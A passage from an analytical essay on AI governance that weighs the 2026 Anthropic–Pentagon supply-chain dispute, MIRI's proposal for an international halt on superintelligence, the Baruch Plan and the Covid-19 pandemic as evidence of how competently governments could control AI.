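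Civilian agencies acted quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the day Trump posted his order, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The military took longer because it was using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. In mid-March, an official said it would take more than a month even to start replacing them (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By September, the Defense Department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

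Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had used two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that Congress passed after 2010 warnings about sabotage | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
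| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the government, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a war, but the company showed that it had no access to models once the military had installed them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Lin thought was hard to reconcile with its talks with the company about using Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive work.

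The appeals court gave the government much more latitude. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority later held that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

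Lin's ruling did not end the blacklisting. Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. After losing in Washington, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear that case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

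### What each side takes the dispute to show

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Thayer (2026) makes this case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on cannot reserve control over lawful uses. On this view, the dispute is about democracy, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

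According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals court has given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who also opposes government stakes in AI companies, said the government had gone far beyond the least restrictive response to any security concern (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*).

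The demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its AI is weak evidence of bad aims. A military may reasonably want one rule for all its suppliers, and the demand doesn't show that officials planned mass surveillance. The government's attempt to punish Anthropic by cutting it off from every company that works with the military is stronger evidence, because the department could have bought AI elsewhere. OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

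The dispute also suggests that private companies can do little to restrain a state. Anthropic's limits relied on the department keeping its word, and rivals were willing to supply the military, so it still had access to AI after Anthropic refused. If four companies could supply the military and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time.

### Replies

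Keeping AI from the state leaves it with companies, which also concentrates power. Davidson and colleagues accept this and worry about company executives as well as presidents. This is also part of why Aschenbrenner wants frontier AI under the government's chain of command. The best answer is to divide control, so that a company cannot act without public oversight and officials cannot use AI for a coup without others noticing. But divided control slows decisions, which is a serious drawback if AI advances as fast as Aschenbrenner expects.

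The Pentagon dispute gives some support to Aschenbrenner's point that courts and elections restrain governments better than boards restrain companies. Anthropic won a court order against the president's measures 17 days after it sued. But the other designation stayed in force throughout, and the appeals court deferred to the government partly because the country was at war. Court orders work only if officials obey them, and a leader who had replaced those officials with loyal AI might ignore a judgment that today's government would follow.

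A different objection to Landau-Taylor's argument is that officials may discover AI's power without any advocate's help. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". His department had learned the model's value by using it. Landau-Taylor could answer that without the safety movement, Anthropic and Claude might not exist. That is a fair point about what advocates did in the 2010s, but a much weaker reason for them to stay silent now. Their warnings may still hasten military programmes, but they may also make officials more careful.

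### Why more competence can make things worse

Suppose a government is given more power over AI. It succeeds in whatever it decides to do with probability c, and there is a probability b that it would abuse the power. Success is worth 10 units if its aims are good and −40 if they are bad, because an AI-backed dictatorship could be very hard to remove. Failure is worth 0 either way. The expected value of giving the government this power is then c × (10(1 − b) − 40b), or c × (10 − 50b).

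| Chance of abuse (b) | Less competent government (c = 0.2) | More competent government (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1 | −4 |

With these invented figures, competence helps if the chance of abuse is below 20% and hurts if it is above. Two people could therefore agree that a government is highly capable but disagree about whether to give it more power. The same reasoning applies to Landau-Taylor's own remedy of improving American institutions in general. If officials would use AI mainly for war, as he predicts, making them better at their jobs would also make them better at using AI for war.

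The example leaves out accidents, which a clumsy government would probably cause more often. It also treats the state as a single body, but competent courts, inspectors and legislators could reduce b while a competent army raises c. Judges who understood AI models well might have tested the Pentagon's claims about Claude more closely instead of deferring to the secretary.

For many of these people, trust in government's ability therefore doesn't predict support for giving it power over AI. Aschenbrenner expects the state to be clumsy but still wants it in charge, while Davidson and colleagues want stronger limits on the state because its AI might work well. Evidence that an agency hires good engineers or meets its deadlines might reassure someone who thinks government is inept, but would give someone who fears abuse more reason to ask who gives the agency its orders.

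## The case for an international halt despite doubts about governments

Some people with a very low opinion of governments still want them to attempt something as difficult as an international halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, wants a halt even though he has argued for years that modern institutions fail at much easier things than controlling AI.

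### Civilizational inadequacy

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about serious problems that persist even though somebody knows how to solve them. His main example is the intravenous food that American hospitals gave to babies who could not digest normally, which contained soybean oil that damaged their livers. In a small trial, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one US hospital could supply the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

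He blames incentives more than stupidity or malice. Decision-makers often gain nothing by fixing a problem, and they struggle to tell a true alarm from the many false ones. Above all, people get stuck in arrangements that no one can leave on their own. A better classified-ads site would struggle to replace Craigslist because buyers and sellers both go where the other group already is, even if everyone would gain by moving together.

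An AI race can have the same structure, as in Grace's game. A critic of institutions might want a treaty partly because a binding agreement could change everyone's behavior at once, while putting wiser people in charge of one company or agency would not end the race. But Yudkowsky's theory predicts that governments will struggle to reach such an agreement, because officials face the same bad incentives and hear the same false alarms.

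Institutions sometimes correct themselves. American hospitals long neglected a five-item checklist that could halve infections from central lines (tubes inserted into large veins). By Yudkowsky's account, infections fell by 43% nationwide once hospitals started to adopt such precautions. That took many years, and governments may not have that long to respond to AI.

In 2021 Yudkowsky discussed with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, how much "competent power" governments would have to apply to reduce the danger. Ngo suggested past efforts as benchmarks, from bans on chemical weapons and the response to Covid-19 up to the two world wars. Yudkowsky thought that only an effort like the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that governments would not come close to it. He later softened this somewhat, because advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single company,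 ASML, and cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control them. He could change his estimate without thinking better of governments because the task looked easier.

### MIRI's change of strategy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy during 2023. It had worked mainly on technical alignment research for years, though in 2020 it had admitted that its latest research push had largely failed. Its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from malicious or careless actors. If governments would not agree to this, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

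MIRI's two reasons were that it had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-viewed page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

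These events showed that officials were willing to listen, but not that governments had become more competent. A senator who asks good questions may still have no way to find a secret data centre. MIRI did not claim that governments had improved. It wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the institute was more hopeful about agreements only "relatively speaking".

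Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed. She thought influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus was more promising than hoping for major regulation within one to three years. In the online discussion, one supporter of the new strategy said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers could solve alignment in time.

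### When a long shot is the best option

A reader familiar with Yudkowsky's thinking wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky does not expect governments to do what he asks. By this account, even if they did, the world would probably still be in great danger, with perhaps a double-digit percentage chance of a good outcome. But he sees no markedly better option, so he thinks people should try anyway.

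The first section's threshold model can include a halt, with q as the chance that governments agree on one and make it work. A failed attempt may be slightly worse than no attempt, because it could restrain careful developers while others carry on. If the chance of a good outcome is c under company-led development, f after a failed attempt and h under a working halt, then attempting a halt is better than company-led development when q exceeds (c − f)/(h − f). The figures below are invented.

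| View of alignment | Company-led (c) | Failed halt (f) | Working halt (h) | Halt is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hopeless in time | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 1.7% |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| Probably manageable | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 41.7% |

Suppose the United States and China each have, independently, only a 0.3 chance of being competent enough. In the first section's example, this was low enough to favour relying on companies. If there is a 0.05 chance that the two agree to a halt, q is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.5%, which is too low for even the greatest pessimist to favour a halt. If public concern raises the chance of agreement to 0.30, q rises to 2.7%, and the pessimist should favour a halt without thinking any better of either government. The overall chance of a good outcome is still only about 1.3%.

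Someone who thinks alignment is merely hard would need much more confidence in governments to support a halt. With the same 0.30 chance of agreement, each government would need about a 65% chance of being competent. For someone in the bottom row, even perfect competence would not be enough. People with low expectations of government can therefore consistently support a halt mainly if they are nearly certain that the alternatives will fail. Small errors in the estimates also matter a lot when every option has a tiny chance of success. If the pessimist's figure for companies should be 0.05 instead of 0.01, a halt is no longer the better option.

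### Stopping and steering

Many supporters of a halt also think that stopping a technology takes less skill than guiding it. Grace made this point about slowing AI, and Scott Alexander gave examples in 2022. He cited European restrictions on genetically modified food and American rules on nuclear power as regulations that had effectively stopped whole industries. Regulations like these can stop an industry without being examples of good government.

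The clumsy rules in these examples did not stop either technology completely. The European Union still imports genetically modified animal feed, and American reactors still produce almost a fifth of the country's electricity. The rules also did not apply abroad. Farmers in the Americas planted modified crops on a huge scale, and France and later China built many reactors. That did not matter to a European who wanted no modified crops nearby, but a halt to superintelligence fails if one country carries on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

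Officials enforcing an international halt would not have to judge whether each new model was safe, but they would need to spy, inspect, negotiate and punish violations. Because competence varies by task, someone could trust the US government more to enforce a halt than to run a licensing system.

But governments would need judgement again when deciding whether to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. MIRI conceded in 2024 that regulators might struggle to recognise when it was safe to proceed. Soares has suggested pursuing human cognitive enhancement instead, partly because officials could judge its success more easily.

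### What a halt would require

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would limit the computing used to train AI, measured in operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The table lists its main requirements, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit of computing power.

| Task | Proposal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
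| Find computing facilities | Move every cluster above 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to monitored sites | Each side will suspect the other of hiding chips |
| Verify their use | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations and supervise it above 10²² | Tamper-resistant monitoring still needs development |
| Stop dangerous research | Prohibit it and monitor the people able to do it | Experiments can be small and ideas are easy to copy |
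| Bind other countries | Use export controls and sanctions, then force as a last resort | Enforcement could start a war |
| Keep the halt in place | Continue for decades if necessary | Many successive leaders must support it |

The limits are strict. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of 16 H100s to one at a well-funded university laboratory. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve a supervised training run.

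Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms need less computing and limits on training alone would not be enough. They cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the level at which supervision starts.

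Research is much harder to police. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that developers created about half of the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Nobody can reliably find every cluster of that size. Watching people is easier, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. He lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, from rewards for whistleblowers to automated reviews of companies' code.

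Governments have experience with some of these measures. The US has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host cannot refuse. But Scher notes that no country has ever used this right, which suggests that governments are reluctant to use such powers against each other.

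Delay makes verification harder. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research themselves by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, so there would be fewer people who could be watched or could inform on it. He considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. The 2025 proposal assumed that governments would act before such systems existed, and warned that later advances could weaken it.

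The halt would also give states new powers to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but they think that letting a few people build superintelligence would concentrate power even more. This argument will not persuade someone who expects several competing developers to build AI safely.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police rival national atomic programmes, so it recommended that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous work, including uranium mining. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June. He added that countries must not be able to veto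 punishment for violations. The US would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition kept the plan from going further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

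Both governments were competent enough to run an atomic programme, but they failed to agree on who should take the first risk, so no international inspectorate was ever tested. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether rivals will agree than about whether they could enforce an agreement. It is still discouraging, because they failed to agree even after the bomb had destroyed two cities and nobody doubted the danger.

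MIRI replies that a country can use an atomic bomb against its enemies, but a superintelligence that nobody can control threatens its owner too. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a halt to military alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. However, this only works if leaders in both countries believe they could not control superintelligence. A leader who hopes to control it has much the same reason to hold out as Stalin had. The two sides are at least more equal now than in 1946, when only one had the bomb.

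The veto remains a problem in MIRI's draft. A council initially made up of the US and China would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so it seems that either country could block an inspection of itself. This makes the agreement easier for a great power to sign than Baruch's plan, but also easier to obstruct, so each side would have to rely heavily on its own spies.

### Campaigns and official positions in late 2026

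Campaigners for a ban became more prominent in 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. Soares also doubts that they would handle one well. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, led by online video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. After the Hugging Face attack, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, demanded licensing and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

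*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that American lawmakers unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, so even a ban would require the US to build a large new institution. The bill could not by itself bind China.

Most governments that want more control have asked for less than a halt. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory pre-deployment testing and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the US nor China was an original signatory. In November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and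 security* (2026) described reliable AI as both a driver of economic and social progress and a shared responsibility.

President Trump told the UN in September that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* But days later, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the channel would meet by November.

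Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. The US had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before they met. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

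These talks resemble the early steps of a path MIRI has outlined. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as those on critical infrastructure, start tracking their own chips, and open secure channels between officials. Later, they would test verification together and negotiate limits on training. Nothing reported from Shenzhen limits training. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against starting with smaller steps that let AI research continue, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late.

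## What the Covid-19 pandemic showed about governments

The Covid-19 pandemic is the most disputed evidence about how governments would handle AI. People who expect a frightening event to make governments act cite it, and so do people who doubt that one would. Experts had warned of such a pandemic for years, and most countries had several weeks' notice.

### Krakovna's comparison with gradual AI progress

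Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made an early version of the argument in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years instead of suddenly. By one definition, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Many people consider this safer because institutions would have time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that governments had the equivalent of all these advantages in the pandemic and mostly wasted them.

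Governments had experience of SARS, a related virus that spread in 2003, but most failed to adapt its lessons to a disease that people could pass on without symptoms. Advanced AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make old precautions fail. Western governments also had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, yet most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. These were cheap precautions against a widely recognised risk, whereas the risk from advanced AI is less tangible. People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who acted in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical.

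Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. In a later comment she added more failures, such as Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice, at least against dangers similar to ones they have faced. Smaller AI disasters might then prepare them for larger ones. The pandemic changed her view of AI risk only slightly, because she already expected little of institutions.

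### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was too pessimistic. Most institutions had acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow for Covid-19, but he expected governments to have years to respond to AI if it progressed gradually. Infections that double every five days multiply by about 4,000 in 60 days, whereas a danger that doubles once a year grows by only about 12% in two months. Shah's argument is good if AI progress is gradual, but much less reassuring if AI could make a decade's progress in a year. Shah also acknowledged that AI might never cause the kind of obvious crisis that speeds up decisions.

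He also pointed out that AI safety researchers hope to prevent dangerous systems from ever being deployed, by learning from failures in weaker ones, so the fair comparison would be with what governments did to prevent pandemics before 2020. He did not know whether they had neglected anything clearly worth doing at the time. Krakovna replied that governments could have reduced contact with wild animals that carry viruses and improved laboratory safety.

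Shah's remaining objection was that the pandemic had created many new problems, such as worldwide shortages, while the basic causes of misaligned AI would stay much the same as systems improved. Another commenter replied that governments had also failed at old, well-understood problems. Shah accepted this and withdrew that part of his argument.

Another critic thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff people would see AI doing more and more of the world's work. Krakovna partly agreed, suggesting that the response in 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparations before 2020 to one lasting years. This distinction is useful because governments neglected the danger for years, then took extraordinary measures within weeks.

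Shah's optimism was limited. He was willing to argue that the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff was below 80%, and probably below 50%. His reason was that people could agree not to build powerful AI if aligning it turned out to be impossible.

### Tests, vaccines and differences between countries

The US and South Korea confirmed their first cases within a day of each other in January 2020. In early February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent test kits to public laboratories, many of which soon found that the kits gave unreliable results. CDC scientists later traced this to contamination and a design flaw. Other laboratories could have filled the gap, but the emergency declaration required them to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their own tests. The FDA did not relax this rule until 29 February. By then South Korea was testing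 more than 10,000 people a day, while the CDC had tested fewer than 500 in total by late February, not counting evacuees from abroad.

This was a failure of competence more than of capacity. The US had the laboratories, money and scientists it needed, but one agency made a faulty product and another agency's rules kept others from replacing it. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index had ranked the US first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th among 195 countries for epidemic preparedness, yet New Zealand kept the virus out for most of the first two years of the pandemic.

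Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up vaccines, went much better. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 with a budget of about $10 billion, which grew to roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. It backed six vaccines of three different types and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which would work, so companies could start manufacturing while trials continued. The FDA authorized the first vaccine on 11 December, 210 days after the announcement. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

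Some of the credit for the vaccines belongs to work done outside the programme. Scientists had studied the underlying technology for decades, and Moderna began its first human trial two months before the programme started. Pfizer accepted a large advance order but no government money for development. Delivery was also slower than promised. Officials had spoken of vaccinating 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a dose by then.

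Operation Warp Speed is good evidence that a government can pay capable companies to produce something quickly when trials can test whether it works. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because nobody has an equally clear test of whether a superintelligence is safe. The programme also accelerated a technology, so its success is better evidence about whether a state could build advanced AI quickly than about whether the state could restrain it.

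Krakovna stressed the weeks that governments wasted, while Aschenbrenner saw a mobilization that was late and crude but dramatic. In late March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of the country's annual output, and within two weeks more than 40 states had told residents to stay at home. The response was also crude. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration later estimated that fraudsters may have received more than $200 billion of the agency's pandemic loans and grants, at least 17% of the total. The two accounts of events can both be accurate, but the writers disagree about whether a late and wasteful response would be good enough for AI.

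Governments also differed greatly. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2020, or about 0.3 per million people. The US recorded about 350,000, or more than 1,000 per million. Yet by mid-May 2021 nearly half of Americans had received a vaccine dose, compared with about 1% of people in Taiwan. Czechia required masks early and avoided the worst of the first wave, but within a year it had one of the highest death rates in the world. How well a government handled one part of the pandemic was not a reliable guide to how well it would handle the next.

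In a 2022 discussion of AI policy, one participant argued from such differences that failure was not inevitable. He thought a good response was only one or two standard deviations better than a typical early one, and therefore achievable. He said it depended partly on whether someone who understood the problem was advising leaders when they panicked. He added that most governments facing a new crisis copy others, so one good example might spread. A critic answered that experience with SARS may explain much of Taiwan's success, and that no country will have comparable experience of superintelligence. Effective precautions against Covid-19, such as good masks and closed borders, were also cheaper and easier to understand than anything comparable for AI.

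People disagreed about which governments had done well. By mid-2022, Australia had recorded about 360 deaths per million, compared with about 3,000 in the US. Some participants thought Australia had obviously succeeded. Others thought that the economic and psychological harm from lockdowns, and rules that stopped citizens from leaving the country, outweighed the lives saved. One argued that a government that locks down regardless of the harm is right only by luck. A successful halt to AI would probably cause the same dispute, since people would see its downsides but not the disaster it prevented.

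### Soares's test

In early 2021, Nate Soares of MIRI advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The possibility that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, though unproven, drew attention to the danger of such work. Soares argued that if governments could not agree on a ban after a pandemic that had killed millions, they would not coordinate on the much harder problem of AI.

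By late 2022 he thought the answer was clear. Despite what he called valiant effort, advocates had achieved almost nothing. The US government was still funding the research and had spent little on measures that might prevent the next pandemic. Yet the advocates faced weak opposition, because the work was often publicly funded and only a few researchers cared much about continuing it. AI, by contrast, has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expected governments to act sensibly after an AI warning shot therefore had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence next time.

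Soares's test was good in some respects, since it concerned a specific policy and he proposed it in advance. However, it tests at least two abilities at once. A government might fail to ban the research because it cannot recognise the danger or cannot get other countries to agree. A purely national AI law would require only the ability to recognise the danger.

### Replies to Soares

The most common reply was that governments can be good at one thing and bad at another, even if the first is harder. One commenter thought this justified perhaps a 10% chance that governments would behave sensibly about AI. Another listed cases in which governments had responded strongly to a threat, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking and the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. By this account, the response depends on factors such as whether the danger has a clear date, threatens decision-makers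 personally and already has a workable remedy. Unlike the Y2K bug, an AI catastrophe might have no exact date or known fix, although a superintelligence would threaten government leaders more directly than Covid-19 did.

A defender of Soares replied that Soares had never claimed governments always fail, only that AI is harder than anything they have succeeded at. On this view, relying on governments means expecting them to perform better than they ever have. The pandemic, the argument went, was a rare chance to see whether outside advocates could get them to do so. If advocates could not even get governments to match their past successes, people should prefer plans that need little government help.

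Others disputed that advocates had achieved so little. Someone who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain concluded that influencing government was easy, effective and neglected. Results in the United States were more mixed. President Biden's administration included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in its original spending plans, but the money was dropped during negotiations in Congress. One person familiar with the effort concluded that its supporters had enough connections to get the money proposed but too little power to protect it. Another pointed out that campaigners normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, so two years of disappointment proved little. This is a sound defence of advocacy in general, but it applies to AI only if advocates have that much time left.

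Another reply was that measures against Covid-19 burdened almost everybody, while rules for frontier AI would burden only a handful of companies, which officials can easily find and inspect. This probably makes AI rules easier to enforce than a lockdown. But it is a poor answer to Soares's example, because a ban on gain-of-function research would burden even fewer people. A small group with a lot to lose may fight regulation hard while the public pays little attention, and AI companies have far more money to do so than virologists.

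Officials can also weaken a ban by interpreting its definitions narrowly. The US paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. One sceptic complained that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had let a leading coronavirus researcher continue by deciding that the work was not gain-of-function research. An AI company could similarly describe a forbidden system as a harmless tool.

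*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* looks back on the whole pandemic and argues that the typical response to a crisis is mediocre, neither disastrous nor excellent. It concludes that AI policy will not help with alignment unless governments become far more competent. It also concludes that people in AI safety worry too much, since the worst outcomes are as unlikely as the best. A commenter replied that a mediocre response to superintelligence might still kill everyone. The pandemic cannot settle that disagreement, because Covid-19 was never likely to cause human extinction, however badly governments responded.

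### The American ban on gain-of-function funding

In 2022, someone asked Soares whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within a year would change his mind about warning shots. The US acted about two and a half years later, on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend funding for such research in the US until officials had written a new policy. The order cited Covid-19 as a reason, so the pandemic eventually helped produce the kind of action Soares had wanted.

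The order also cancelled a new policy for reviewing research on dangerous pathogens the day before it was due to take effect. Officials had written the policy under Biden, and universities had prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Trump gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took 441 days.

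In the meantime, agencies had to apply a broad definition to thousands of existing projects. In June 2025, NIH told researchers that it would end or suspend work that met the definition. It soon suspended more than 40 awards, and an official's letter listed another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards, many of them basic research. The order's definition covers work that makes a pathogen resistant to treatment, so it may also include ordinary studies of how bacteria survive drugs. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so suspending useful research on it does harm.

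The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, finally banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition. Borderline projects can still receive money if a new independent panel decides they fall outside the ban. Researchers must judge their own proposals first, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report no problem. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

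Much of this still depended on how the policy was implemented. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and universities had until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The American Society for Microbiology warned that its broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favoured tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules less clear.

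The ban also covers only research that the federal government pays for. In his order, Trump had asked for a strategy on other research within 180 days, and a proposal for any new laws it would need. More than a year later, the U.S. Government policy still left privately funded work to a group of officials who would "explore" further action. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation. New federal rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen, also cover only federally funded research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* calls on Congress to extend them to everyone else.

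Soares's claim that nothing had changed is therefore out of date, but governments have not passed his test of international coordination, because the American policy only encourages other countries to stop. The policy is also a poor model for AI. Soares noted that laboratories often depend on public money, so a government can restrict much of their work by refusing to fund it. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, so to restrict them the US would need the kind of law it has not yet passed for pathogens.

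### How much the pandemic should change an estimate

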